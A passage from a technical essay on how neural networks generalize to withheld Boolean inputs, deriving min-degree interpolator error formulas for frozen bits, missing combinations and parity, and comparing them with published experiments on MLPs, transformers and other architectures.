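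The calculation is simpler if all the shares equal the same β. The learned function is then (1 − β + βx_k) times the frozen function, which on withheld strings is 1 − 2β times the frozen function. If the target is ±1-valued, the answer is off by 2β where x_k is not pivotal and by 2 − 2β where it is. Writing I for the influence, the error is

(1 − I)β² + I(1 − β)².

| Influence | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
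|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0 |

At β = ½ the learner outputs 0 on every withheld string, so the error is ¼ for every target. At β = 1 it outputs the negative of the frozen function and is right exactly where the frozen function is wrong. The error is lowest when β equals the influence I, where it is I(1 − I). A uniform leak lowers the error when β is between 0 and 2I, so a small leak helps for any bit that matters much to the target. If a network's error is clearly above the influence, the leakage is probably large, or concentrated in monomials that should not contain the frozen bit.

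The share β_S is undefined when c_S is zero. This happens, for example, when the target is the larger of two bits, ½(1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂), and x₁ is frozen at +1. Every training label is then +1, and the coefficients of x₂ and x₁x₂ add up to zero, so a learner could give them any opposite values t and −t without affecting the fit. In such cases, one can replace β_S c_S in the formula with the learned coefficient of S∪k.

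### Linear regression and the even split

Linear regression is a simple case in which gradient descent does not ignore the frozen bit. The target is a constant plus a multiple of each bit, and the model is

b + w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n,

with b and the weights adjusted to reduce the squared loss. The constant and x_k are the only pair that training cannot tell apart.

For each training string, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is twice the model's error on that string. The derivative with respect to w_k is the same number multiplied by x_k, which is always 1. Every step therefore changes b and w_k by the same amount, so w_k − b keeps its initial value. The sum b + w_k approaches the correct value c = f̂(∅) + f̂({k}), where f̂(∅) is the target's constant term. At a learning rate of γ, the gap between the sum and c is multiplied by 1 − 4γ at each step. For the other weights the factor is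 1 − 2γ, because only one parameter corrects each of those errors.

A fixed difference and a known sum determine both parameters. If they start out equal, each ends at c/2, which is a share of β = ½, and the formula for leakage gives

error = (f̂({k}) − c/2)² = (f̂(∅) − f̂({k}))²/4.

If b and w_k start at independent random values with the same mean and with variance σ², their initial difference has a mean square of 2σ², which raises the expected error by σ²/2. The resulting expected error is the one in Theorem 2 of Abbe and colleagues, apart from a term that vanishes exponentially with training time.

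| Target's constant | Target's coefficient of x_k | Learned value of each | Error | Influence of x_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ½ | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | ½ | 2.25 | 1 |

(The errors in the table are for equal starting values.)

Abbe and colleagues put the fourth case first in their theorem. If the frozen function averages zero, the expected error equals the influence up to the term from the starting values. This is correct, but it is little evidence of a preference for low degree, because the constant and the coefficient of x_k cancel on the training data. Splitting their zero sum evenly gives the same result as ignoring x_k. In the other cases, regression gives the constant and the frozen bit equal weight. It does better than ignoring the bit when the constant lies between −1 and 3 times the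 coefficient of x_k, and worse outside that range.

An even split also minimizes b² + w_k² for a given sum, so regression started from zero finds the minimum-norm interpolator. Pushkin and colleagues note that gradient descent from zero also finds the minimum-norm solution in random features models. But the norm in those models is that of the trainable parameters, which are not the coefficients of the learned function, so a small norm can go with a very uneven split between two monomials.

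The even split in regression comes from having one parameter for the constant and one for x_k, with equal step sizes. A linear network stacks several layers with no nonlinear function between them, and each layer has its own biases. Abbe and colleagues point out that with L layers, the constant seen in training is a sum of L + 1 terms, L from biases and one from the frozen bit. If all the terms contributed equally, the leakage would be 1/(L + 1), which is ½ for plain regression and shrinks as layers are added.

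For the target 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ − … + 12x₁₁ with x₁₁ frozen, the sum to divide is 13 and the influence is 144. With L layers, equal contributions would give an error of (12 − 13/(L + 1))², which is 30.25 for one layer, about 77 for three and about 114 for nine. The error therefore approaches the influence as the network gets deeper. This argument is heuristic, because the terms need not be equal. Abbe and colleagues give a similar argument for small initial weights. In that case, the last layer's bias moves much faster than any other parameter early in training and fits most of the constant before the weights attached to x₁₁ have changed much.

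## Test error for several frozen coordinates and for missing combinations

When training freezes a single bit, a learner that ignores the bit has a half-square error on the cube equal to the bit's influence. With several frozen bits, the error can be far from the sum of their influences. For example, each bit in the product x₁x₂ has influence 1, so the sum is 2. If both bits are always +1 in training, the frozen function is the constant 1, which is wrong on half of the cube. For outputs of ±1, the half-square error is twice the fraction of wrong answers on the cube, so here it is 1.

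The sum of the influences can also be far smaller than the test error. In the minimum of ten bits, each bit has an influence of 1/512, so the ten influences add up to about 0.02. If training holds all ten bits at +1, every training label is +1. The frozen function is then wrong on 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations, and its error is 1.998.

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues left holdouts other than a single frozen bit to future work. In the later paper, they describe the min-degree interpolator for a set of frozen bits and for a single missing combination, but give no general formula for its error in either case. Both formulas follow from Parseval's identity in a few lines.

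### Several frozen bits

Let K be a set of k frozen bits, and let z be the pattern of values they keep throughout training. Write x_K for the values of these bits in a given string. We can group the monomials of the target by the frozen bits they contain:

f(x) = Σ χ_S(x_K) g_S, over all subsets S of K.

Each g_S depends only on the unfrozen bits. With one frozen bit x_k, the decomposition reduces to the earlier f = A + x_kB, where g_∅ = A and g_{k} = B.

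In training, every χ_S(x_K) has the constant value χ_S(z). Take a monomial R made of unfrozen bits. Multiplying it by any product of frozen bits gives a larger monomial that equals R or −R on every training string. The min-degree interpolator therefore puts all the weight on R, which makes it the frozen function, the target with z substituted for x_K. Abbe and colleagues give this substitution rule in an appendix. The target minus the frozen function is

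Σ χ_S(x_K) g_S − Σ χ_S(z) g_S, over all nonempty S.

The empty set drops out because χ_∅ is always 1. Every monomial in the first sum contains a frozen bit and no monomial in the second sum does, so the mean squares of the two sums add. Let ‖h‖² be the mean of h² over the cube, and let I_K be the total squared weight of all monomials that contain at least one bit of K. Then

half-square error on the cube = ½[I_K + ‖Σ χ_S(z) g_S‖²], over all nonempty S.

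With one frozen bit, both terms in the brackets equal the bit's influence, so the formula gives the earlier result.

With more frozen bits, the terms in this sum can reinforce each other or cancel, depending on z. For example, in the target x₁ + x₂, each bit has influence 1 and no monomial contains both, so I_K is 2, the sum of the influences. If both bits are +1 in training, the learner always outputs 2 and its error is 3. If they are +1 and −1, it always outputs 0 and its error is 1.

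These two errors average 2, which is I_K. For every target, the average error over all 2^k patterns z equals I_K. Expanding ‖Σ χ_S(z) g_S‖² gives one term for each pair of subsets S and S′, with the factor χ_S(z)χ_S′(z). Averaged over z, this factor is 0 when S and S′ differ and 1 when they are equal. This leaves the sum of ‖g_S‖² over nonempty S, which is I_K, so the average error is ½[I_K + I_K] = I_K. Minzer (2021), in *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*, proves the underlying identity one coefficient at a time, for functions in which some bits have been set at random.

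For the majority of three bits with x₁ and x₂ frozen, the pieces are g_∅ = ½x₃, ½ for each frozen bit alone, and −½x₃ for the pair. The three pieces other than g_∅ each have a squared weight of ¼, so I_K = ¾.

| Training values of x₁ and x₂ | Frozen function | ‖Σ χ_S(z) g_S‖² | Half-square error on the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1 | 5/4 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | x₃ | 1/4 | ½ |
| −1, +1 | x₃ | 1/4 | ½ |
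| −1, −1 | −1 | 5/4 | 1 |

The average is ¾. The two influences add up to 1, which is correct only when the first two voters agree in training. In that case they decide every vote, so the learner doesn't need the third voter, x₃. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the learner copies x₃, which is on the winning side in three quarters of all votes.

For a ±1-valued target, I_K is twice the probability that replacing the bits in K with fresh coin flips changes the output. I_K is therefore easy to estimate, even for long strings, by drawing random strings, redrawing the bits in K, and doubling the share of strings whose label changes.

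The error for a particular pattern can be very different from this average. It is at least ½I_K, since the second term cannot be negative, and at most 2^(k−1) I_K, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the 2^k − 1 terms of the sum. The minimum of ten bits reaches the upper limit. Its 1,023 nonconstant monomials all have the coefficient 1/512, and they add with the same sign when every bit is +1 in training. I_K is about 0.0039, so the error is 512 times that, or 1.998. For any other training pattern, the learner always answers −1 and its error is 1/512. A pattern chosen at random would almost certainly avoid the large error, but freezing every bit at +1 by convention would produce it.

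O'Donnell defines a different measure for groups of bits, coalitional influence, which is the probability that the group can still change the outcome after all the other bits have been set at random. For a single bit and a ±1-valued target, both measures equal the ordinary influence. For two of three voters under majority rule, the coalitional influence is 1, because two voters who act together always control the result, while I_K is ¾. For the minimum of ten bits, with all ten in the group, the coalitional influence is 1 and I_K is 0.0039. I_K is the relevant measure because the test error depends on how often the output changes when the bits vary at random.

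### One missing combination

Suppose now that the bits in K vary in training but never take one particular combination of values z. The withheld share of the cube is 2^(−k). Every interpolator has the form

f(x) + A · Π(1 + z_j x_j), over all j in K,

where A is any function of the other bits. The product equals 2^k if the bits in K match z and 0 otherwise. For z = (−1, −1) it is the generator (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂).

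Expanding the product gives every monomial in the bits of K exactly once, with a coefficient of +1 or −1. A monomial R in A therefore changes the coefficients of 2^k monomials, of which the highest-degree one is R times all the bits in K. Choosing A to cancel these highest-degree monomials gives the smallest degree profile, and this requires A = −χ_K(z) g_K, where g_K collects the part of the target in which every bit of K appears. Abbe and colleagues give a longer proof that removing these monomials produces the min-degree interpolator.

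On a withheld string, the product is 2^k, so the learner is off by 2^k g_K, up to sign. Squaring and averaging gives

GOTU error = 4^k W_K,

where W_K is the total squared weight of the monomials that contain every bit of K. The corresponding half-square error on the cube is 2^(k−1) W_K. O'Donnell has a general notation that covers both this weight and I_K. It assigns to each subset S of K the squared weight of all monomials whose overlap with K is exactly S. W_K is the weight for S = K, and I_K is the sum over all nonempty S.

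For k = 1, the formula again gives four times the influence. For x₁x₂ without (−1, −1), W_K is 1 and the GOTU error is 16, which matches the familiar answer of −3 instead of +1. The majority of three bits has one monomial that contains both x₁ and x₂, with a squared coefficient of ¼. If (−1, −1) never occurs in these two positions, the GOTU error is 16 · ¼ = 4. The learned function is

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃),

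which equals 2x₃ − 1 on the withheld strings. Its answers there are +1 and −3, and each is 2 away from the correct −1.

If no monomial of the target contains every bit of K, the learner recovers the target exactly. In the four-bit pointer function, x₂ and x₄ never share a window, and no monomial contains both, so withholding all strings with x₂ = x₄ = −1 causes no error. Withholding all strings with x₂ = x₃ = −1 gives a GOTU error of 8. When the pointer is +1, it selects the missing window, and the learner outputs −3 instead of +1. When the pointer is −1, the target does not depend on x₂, and the learner is correct. Freezing x₂ removes twice as many strings from training but gives a GOTU error of only 2. Over the whole cube, the half-square error is still larger for the missing window (1) than for the frozen bit (½), even though the missing window covers fewer strings.

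A frozen function copies the label of one seen string, so its answers stay within the target's range. The errors are larger for a missing combination because the learner adds and subtracts the labels of all 2^k − 1 seen strings that differ from the withheld one only in K. For two bits with (−1, −1) missing, this is the earlier formula for additive targets. If the labels are ±1, the answer for two bits can range from −3 to +3, and for k bits the limits are ±(2^k − 1). With these labels, the answer combines an odd number of odd numbers, so it is always odd and is either exactly right or off by at least 2.

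A learner can have a large squared error and still predict the right label. For the minimum of k bits with the all −1 combination missing, the correct value on the withheld inputs is −1. The learner outputs −3 when k is even and +1 when k is odd. The GOTU error is 4 in both cases, but the sign of the output is right only for even k. Clipping outputs to the range from −1 to +1 removes the overshoot, lowering the GOTU error from 16 to 4 for x₁x₂ and from 4 to 2 for the majority example.

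Leakage also has a simpler effect with one missing combination than with a frozen bit. If a network keeps a share β of the target's coefficient on every monomial that contains all of K, it learns β times the target plus (1 − β) times the min-degree interpolator. Every mistake is multiplied by 1 − β, so the GOTU error becomes (1 − β)² · 4^k W_K, and a leak of 10% lowers an error of 16 to about 13. A uniform leak of this kind always moves the network towards the target, whereas leakage with a frozen bit can put weight on monomials that should not have any.

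### Missing products

Let P be a set of bits whose product is never −1 in training. Multiplying any monomial by χ_P gives a partner with the same value on every training string. Suppose the target has coefficient a on the smaller of two partners and b on the larger. The min-degree interpolator puts a + b on the smaller one. On withheld strings the partners have opposite signs, so the correct combined coefficient is a − b, and the learner is off by 2b. Adding up all the pairs gives

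GOTU error = 4 · (squared weight of all monomials that have a smaller partner).

This is complete when P has an odd number of bits. When P has an even number, two partners can have the same size. If they do, the smallest degree profile splits their combined weight equally, so their contributions cancel on the withheld strings and the pair adds (a − b)² to the GOTU error.

Abbe and colleagues tested networks on a target of this kind,

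x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁,

with all strings where x₁x₂x₃ = −1 withheld. In training, x₁x₂ always equals x₃, x₂x₃ equals x₁, and x₃x₁ equals x₂, so the min-degree interpolator is

x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂.

Every monomial in the target has a smaller partner, so the GOTU error is 4 · (1 + 1.5625 + 2.25) = 19.25. On withheld strings, x₁x₂ equals −x₃ and the other two identities also change sign, so the learner outputs the negative of the target. At (−1, +1, +1), for instance, the target is −3.75 and the learner outputs +3.75. Always answering 0 on the withheld strings would give a quarter of that error, 4.8125.

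The smallest case with ties has two voters who always agree in training. If the target is the majority of three votes and x₁ = x₂ in training, then x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ are partners, and their coefficients of ½ and −½ cancel. The bits x₁ and x₂ are partners of equal size and keep ½ each, so the learner ends up with ½(x₁ + x₂). When the first two voters disagree at test time, the third voter decides the result but the learner outputs 0, so the GOTU error is 1.

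(For two voters who always disagree, Abbe and colleagues suggest replacing x₁ with ½(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ with ½(x₂ − x₁). This is right for monomials that contain only one of the two bits. But x₁x₂ is always −1 in training, so it should become −1, while replacing both factors gives ½(x₁x₂ − 1).)

The next table compares withheld regions for one target, the majority of three bits.

| Withheld from training | Withheld strings, out of 8 | GOTU error | Half-square error on the cube |
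|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | 4 | 2 | ½ |
| All but x₁ = x₂ = +1 | 6 | 8/3 | 1 |
| All but x₁ = +1, x₂ = −1 | 6 | 4/3 | ½ |
| x₁ = x₂ = −1 | 2 | 4 | ½ |
| x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ = −1 | 4 | 1 | ¼ |
| x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | 4 | 1 | ¼ |

The size of the withheld region does not predict the error well. Withholding one string adds as much error on the cube as withholding six, because the learner outputs −5 on that string instead of −1. Withholding half the cube by a condition on a product of coordinates adds the least error.

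### Parity on strings with few −1s

The overshoot becomes extreme when training inputs contain at most r entries equal to −1 and the target is a product of k > r bits. The earlier lower bound of C(k−1, r)² on the squared error over the cube (Theorem 22 of Abbe and colleagues) uses only the constant term of the min-degree interpolator, but the full interpolator is also easy to write down.

Let s be the number of −1s among the k bits. The target is (−1)^s, which we can write as (1 − 2)^s and expand with the binomial theorem:

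(−1)^s = 1 − 2·C(s,1) + 4·C(s,2) − … + (−2)^s.

The term (−2)^i C(s,i) equals the sum of the products of (x_j − 1) over all sets of i of the k bits, so it is a polynomial of degree i in the bits. Stopping the expansion after i = r therefore gives a polynomial of degree r. It still matches the target on every training string, because s is at most r there and C(s,i) is 0 whenever i is greater than s. Only one interpolator has degree r or less, so this is the min-degree interpolator.

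If s = r + 1, only one term is missing, and the learner is off by 2^(r+1). The error grows quickly as s increases further. With 15 bits and a limit of r = 10, the string of fifteen −1s has the label −1, but the learner outputs 1,579,007.

By the same calculation as for the constant term, the interpolator's coefficient on each monomial of j bits is ±C(k−j−1, r−j), for j up to r. The target has none of these monomials, and the interpolator lacks the target's only monomial, so the exact squared error over the cube is

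1 + Σ C(k, j) · C(k−j−1, r−j)², for j from 0 to r.

With 15 bits and a limit of 10, this is about 226 million, compared with a lower bound of about one million.

The exact error can also be used to check the bound in the published proof, which is misprinted with r + 1 in place of r. The values below are for a product of five bits, averaged over the cube and not halved.

| Most −1s allowed in training | Withheld strings, out of 32 | Bound in the theorem | Misprinted bound | Exact error |
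|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 16 | 36 | 22 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 16 | 92 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 1 | 112 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 32 |

The misprinted bound is larger than the exact error in the first row, so it cannot be right in general. The theorem's bound holds in every row but is loose, especially when few strings are missing.

Adding strings with more −1s to the training set can increase the total error. Raising the limit from one −1 per string to three shrinks the withheld region from 26 strings to 6, but the error on the cube rises from 22 to 112. The learner can then fit a polynomial of higher degree, which has larger errors on the strings that are still missing. The GOTU error, which averages over those strings alone, rises with each row, from about 27 to 184, 597 and 1,024.

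## Errors measured on trained networks

The formulas for the min-degree interpolator predict a network's error only if training produces that interpolator. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether it does, mostly on inputs of 11 to 40 bits. In the first experiments, which froze a single bit, fully connected networks and transformers came close to the prediction. Later work found settings where the same architectures put substantial weight on higher-degree monomials.

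### Pointer functions with one frozen bit

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues compared three architectures. The first was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, with four hidden layers of 512, 1,024, 512 and 64 units. The second was a 12-layer transformer that first turned each bit into a vector of 256 numbers. The third was an MLP-Mixer, which had the same depth and encoding as the transformer but combined information from different positions with small fully connected networks instead of attention.

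For each target, the researchers held one bit at +1, trained a network until its error on seen strings was around 0.01 or less, and then measured the half-square error over the whole cube. They repeated this for every bit outside the pointer. The first experiment had three pointer bits and eight other bits, so testing each of the eight with three architectures and 40 runs per combination took 960 trained networks. The training sets were large because the aim was to see how networks behave on withheld strings after fitting the seen ones.

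The target in that experiment took a majority vote over a window of three bits, with fewer bits in the windows at the end of the string. Bit 4 belongs to only one window and has an influence of 0.0625. Bits 6 to 9 each belong to three full windows and have an influence of 0.1875. Bit 11 has the largest influence, 0.219, because it is the only bit in the last window. The errors of the MLP and the transformer were close to the influence for all eight bits. The Mixer's errors rose and fell with the influence but were higher.

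Abbe and colleagues examined the learned coefficients to explain the Mixer's higher error. With bit 6 frozen, the training data determine only the sum, 0.1875, of the constant and the coefficient of x₆. The MLP and the transformer put most of this on the constant, while the Mixer divided it evenly. They concluded that the Mixer's error is higher because it has a weaker preference for low degree. This can't be the whole explanation, because all of the 0.1875 belongs to x₆ in the target, so an even split lowers the error from these two coefficients. The excess must come from other monomials to which the Mixer wrongly attached x₆, or from an imperfect fit on the seen strings.

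In the next experiment, the windows wrap around, so that all bits outside the pointer have the same influence, and the window length varies. The errors of all three architectures followed the influence closely, although with parity and windows of four bits the MLP and the Mixer still had errors of 0.05 to 0.10 on seen strings.

The largest pointer functions had four pointer bits and 20 bits in total. For p pointer bits and windows of length w, the influence formula predicts an error of w/2^p times the influence of one bit on the window's rule. The table compares this prediction with the average half-square error on the cube over 20 runs.

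| Rule | Window length | Influence of one bit on the rule | Predicted error | MLP | Transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 1/2 | 0.0625 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
| Parity | 3 | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.329 |
| Majority | 3 | 1/2 | 0.0938 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.194 |
| Majority | 4 | 3/16 | 0.0469 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.094 |

(The influence in the last row is small because ties count as 0. In the published formulas for majority, p + w − 1 and p + w have to be exponents of 2. If one reads p + w − 1 as a factor, the prediction for windows of three would be 0.5.)

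The errors of the MLP and the transformer are within 10% of the prediction in every row. The small excess is probably real in some cases. For the MLP on parity, the 95% confidence interval of 0.202 to 0.210 excludes the predicted 0.1875, though an imperfect fit on seen strings could account for part of the gap. The Mixer's errors are 1.75 to 2.1 times the prediction. On parity, its error is higher than the 0.25 that results from answering 0 on every withheld string.

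These larger experiments used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, while the first experiment used stochastic gradient descent. The agreement with the influence therefore doesn't depend on one optimizer.

### Sums of products

A pointer function applies the same rule to every window, and a network might exploit this regularity. Abbe and colleagues also tested two targets without it. One was

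x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃ + 3x₃x₄ + … + 10x₁₀x₁₁,

in which the influence ranges from 1 for x₁ to 181 for x₁₀. The MLP and the transformer were again close to the influence, and the Mixer followed its trend with an offset.

The other target was a staircase, a sum in which each monomial adds one bit to the one before:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄.

Here x_k appears in 15 − k monomials, so its influence falls from 14 for the first bit to 1 for the last. Only the MLP stayed close to these values. The transformer now showed an offset too, as did the Mixer.

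Abbe and colleagues again attribute the offsets to a weaker preference for low degree, and the coefficients learned with x₈ frozen do show a weaker preference. But on this target, this would usually reduce the error, because seven of the target's monomials contain x₈. With x₈ frozen, the influence is 7. If a network put a quarter of every learned coefficient on the matching monomial that contains x₈, its error would be 4. An error above 7 would mean that the leakage is mostly in monomials that should not contain x₈.

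### Linear networks

Plain linear regression splits the learned constant evenly between the bias and the frozen bit's weight, and a heuristic argument suggests that deeper linear networks put less of it on the frozen bit. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues tested this on the target 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + … + 12x₁₁ with hidden layers of 256 units. As they added layers, the error moved from the value for plain regression towards the frozen bit's influence.

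Smaller initial weights also brought the error closer to the influence. In a network with three layers, the researchers drew each layer's starting weights uniformly between −N^(−α) and N^(−α), where N is the number of inputs to that layer, and raised α from 0.5 to 2.5. For a layer with 256 inputs, this shrinks the range from about ±0.06 to about ±0.000001. They trained until the loss fell below 10⁻⁸, so errors on seen strings did not affect this result.

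The journal version of the later paper by Abbe and colleagues, published in 2024, added an experiment on the mechanism. In a linear network, the weights attached to a frozen bit receive the same updates as the biases of the first layer. If those biases contribute almost nothing to the learned constant, neither does the frozen bit. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with four layers on a linear function of 13 bits and measured how much of the constant came from the biases of each layer. As they reduced the initial weights, the last layer's bias came to supply nearly all of it. This supports their conjecture about deep linear networks, which they had proved only for two layers. The support is indirect because the experiment didn't freeze a bit.

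### Four kinds of network on 15 bits

In 2023, Abbe and colleagues withheld other regions of the cube. They used 15-bit inputs and tracked the coefficients of the learned function during training instead of comparing errors.

The experiments used the MLP from 2022, a transformer in which every position can attend to every other, a random features model with 8,192 features, and a mean-field network, which also trains its 65,536 hidden units and averages their outputs. The three targets were x₁x₂, with the combination (−1, −1) withheld from training; the earlier sum of three weighted products, with inputs where x₁x₂x₃ = −1 withheld; and the cyclic sum of 15 products, with strings that start with three −1s withheld.

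The transformer and the random features model learned functions very close to the min-degree interpolator for all three targets. The MLP and the mean-field network also put most of the weight on low-degree monomials, but they left a noticeable share on higher-degree ones. The MLP had the same layer sizes as in 2022, so its good match with one frozen bit did not guarantee an equally good match for other regions.

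The results were similar when the target was the majority function on three bits of a 40-bit input and the training data excluded inputs with −1 in both of the first two positions. The random features model learned the min-degree interpolator, the transformer learned it with slight leakage, and the other two models had more leakage. No network learned the majority function itself, although it is symmetric in its three bits and the min-degree interpolator is not.

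The random features model did not always fully drop the frozen bit. Abbe and colleagues mostly used this model with the standard ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. On the target x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆ with x₁ frozen, the ReLU version dropped x₁ from the first product but split the second evenly between x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆. Random ReLU features contain products of three bits only about as strongly as products of four, so the model does not favour the smaller product. With the activation (1 + z)⁶, which does not have this limitation, the model dropped x₁ from both products.

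In the length generalization experiment on the product of all 15 bits, the MLP's learned function contained less of the full product and more low-degree monomials as the limit on −1s fell from 10 to 6. The theory predicts a shift in this direction. The reported results include the squared weight at each degree but no test error, so they don't show whether a network's outputs on the longest strings get nearly as large as those of the min-degree interpolator.

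The same tendency can be useful when no region is withheld. Abbe and colleagues trained an MLP in stages, starting with strings that contain few −1s and raising the limit on −1s whenever the loss fell below 0.001. At each stage, a low-degree function fits the data, and its monomials are a starting point for the next stage. With this curriculum, the network learned the product of 30 bits, which it had failed to learn from the same samples in random order.

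### Learning rate and irrelevant bits

The amount of leakage also depends on the learning rate. When Abbe and colleagues trained the MLP on x₁x₂ without (−1, −1), higher learning rates increased the share on x₁x₂. The share stayed below one half at every rate they tried, and the network could not be trained at rates above 0.2. In their other experiments they used moderate rates to keep training stable, which probably also kept the leakage low.

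The result also depends on how many input bits don't affect the target. In the journal version, Abbe and colleagues trained networks on the product of four bits, with one of them frozen, and varied the length of the input. When the input had only these four bits, the transformer almost recovered the correct function on the withheld strings. When they added a few irrelevant bits, the higher-degree share fell rapidly and the transformer again ignored the frozen bit. The exception is therefore narrow, since an input of four bits leaves only eight strings for training and eight for testing.

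When the target was x₁x₂ and (−1, −1) was withheld from training, the transformer stayed near the min-degree interpolator even with very short inputs. The random features model approached it only as the input grew longer, as one would expect from a theorem about large n.

### Causal attention

Most language models are transformers with causal attention, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. This restriction suits next-word prediction, but a task with one numerical answer and no natural order of the bits doesn't need it. Abbe and colleagues tried causal attention in 2024 because other researchers had found that causal transformers without position embeddings do well on some length generalization tasks. Position embeddings are learned vectors that mark where each bit stands in the input. Without them, a transformer with unrestricted attention can't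 tell one order of the bits from another, but a causal transformer can because later positions have access to more of the input.

The target was the product of two of the 16 input bits, one of which was frozen during training. Leakage is the share of the learned coefficient that falls on the two-bit product, averaged over ten runs.

| Positions of the two bits | Frozen position | Leakage without position embeddings | Leakage with position embeddings |
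|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15 and 16 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15 and 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 and 14 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 and 14 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The leakage formula converts the share of 0.55 in the first row to a half-square error of about (1 − 0.55)² = 0.20 on the cube, whereas the error predicted from the frozen bit's influence is 1. But when the other bit of the same pair was frozen, the leakage was close to zero and the error was close to 1.

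The two large values occur when the frozen bit is the first or the last in the string. In a causal network, the first position can attend only to itself, and only the last can attend to every position. This may partly explain the large values, but the table covers only a few of the possible placements, and Abbe and colleagues leave the question open. Position embeddings removed most of the effect. With both position embeddings and unrestricted attention, the leakage was negligible wherever the bits were placed.

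### A penalty for asymmetry

Abbe and colleagues also tried to steer a transformer away from the min-degree interpolator. They used the cyclic target, since a learner that knew about the symmetry could infer almost all the missing labels. To the training loss they added the average of

(f(x) − f(πx))²,

where f is the network's function, x is a random string and πx is the same string with its bits in a random order. At each training step, they estimated this penalty from 256 random strings and one random reordering. The penalty needs no labels, so the strings can come from the withheld region.

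Without the penalty, the transformer's squared error (without the factor of 1/2), averaged over the whole cube, was 8.14 with a standard deviation of 0.9. This is close to the min-degree prediction of 8, which is the average when the error is 64 on an eighth of the cube and zero elsewhere. With the penalty, the error fell to 0.95, and the network recovered most of the missing product x₁x₂x₃.

The penalty doesn't quite fit the target, because it is zero only for functions that stay the same under every reordering of the bits, while the cyclic target stays the same only when all the bits shift around the circle. Averaged over all reorderings, the penalty is about 29.0 for the target and about 37.8 for the min-degree interpolator, so it still favors the target. Among weighted averages of the two functions, all of which fit the training data, the penalty is lowest when the target has a weight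 of about 85%. A network that learned this average would therefore fit the training data perfectly but miss part of x₁x₂x₃. A penalty that averaged only over shifts around the circle would be zero for the target, but choosing it would require knowing the exact symmetry in advance.

### A rerun with a smaller transformer

In August 2026, Ma and colleagues published new measurements, using code that builds on the original. Their standard transformer had four layers instead of 12, and they lowered the learning rate during training, which Abbe and colleagues had not done. The table shows squared errors that are averaged over five runs and not halved.

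| Target and withheld region | Error averaged over | Min-degree prediction | Measured error | Accuracy on withheld strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂, without (−1, −1) | Whole cube | 4 | 1.41 | 0% |
| Cyclic sum, without (−1, −1, −1) | Whole cube | 8 | 4.00 | 4% |
| Majority of 3, without (−1, −1) | Whole cube | 1 | 0.35 | 60% |
| Three weighted products, without x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | Withheld strings | 19.25 | 14.98 | — |

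All four errors are well below the prediction, so this transformer leaked much more than the one in the earlier experiments. On x₁x₂, an error of 1.41 corresponds to a leakage of about 0.4 and an output of about −1.4 on withheld strings, instead of −3. The correct answer is +1, so the network still got every withheld string wrong. On the cyclic target, the comparison is less clear because the network also made mistakes on seen strings.

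The 60% for majority is an average over runs with very different scores. The correct answer on the withheld strings is −1, and the min-degree interpolator gives −3 on half of them and +1 on the rest. A network near that interpolator therefore scores 50%, and one that leaks more than half of the weight scores 100%. Four runs at about 50% and one at 100% would give the average of 60% and the standard deviation of 22 points. The random starting weights alone may therefore determine whether the same network, trained on the same strings, gets half or all of the withheld strings right.

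The two sets of results could differ because of the depth, the learning rate or some other detail of training. Whatever the cause, leakage is not a fixed property of transformers. The general preference for low degree did reappear, since on x₁x₂ the network made the kind of errors the theory predicts.

Ma and colleagues' attention mask, which favours interaction between the relevant bits, removed nearly all errors on three of the targets. On the three weighted products, it lowered the error on withheld strings only from 14.98 to 5.44. In control experiments, a mask with random or uniform starting values left the accuracy for x₁x₂ at 0%, so the extra adjustable numbers were not the reason the mask works. Setting up the network's ordinary attention weights to produce the same pattern also gave 0%, because training soon erased the pattern. The mask also had to be strong, since accuracy was 0%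 with starting values of ±5, averaged 59% with ±10, and reached 100% with ±20.

### Longer inputs, other losses and pretrained models

Inputs of up to 40 bits are much shorter than the text that language models process, and theory gives a reason to be careful about longer ones. The sensitivity of a string is the number of its bits that, when flipped alone, change the function's output. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that when inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights computes a function that has at least one string of sensitivity zero. Its experiments suggest that the bias towards low sensitivity persists after training.

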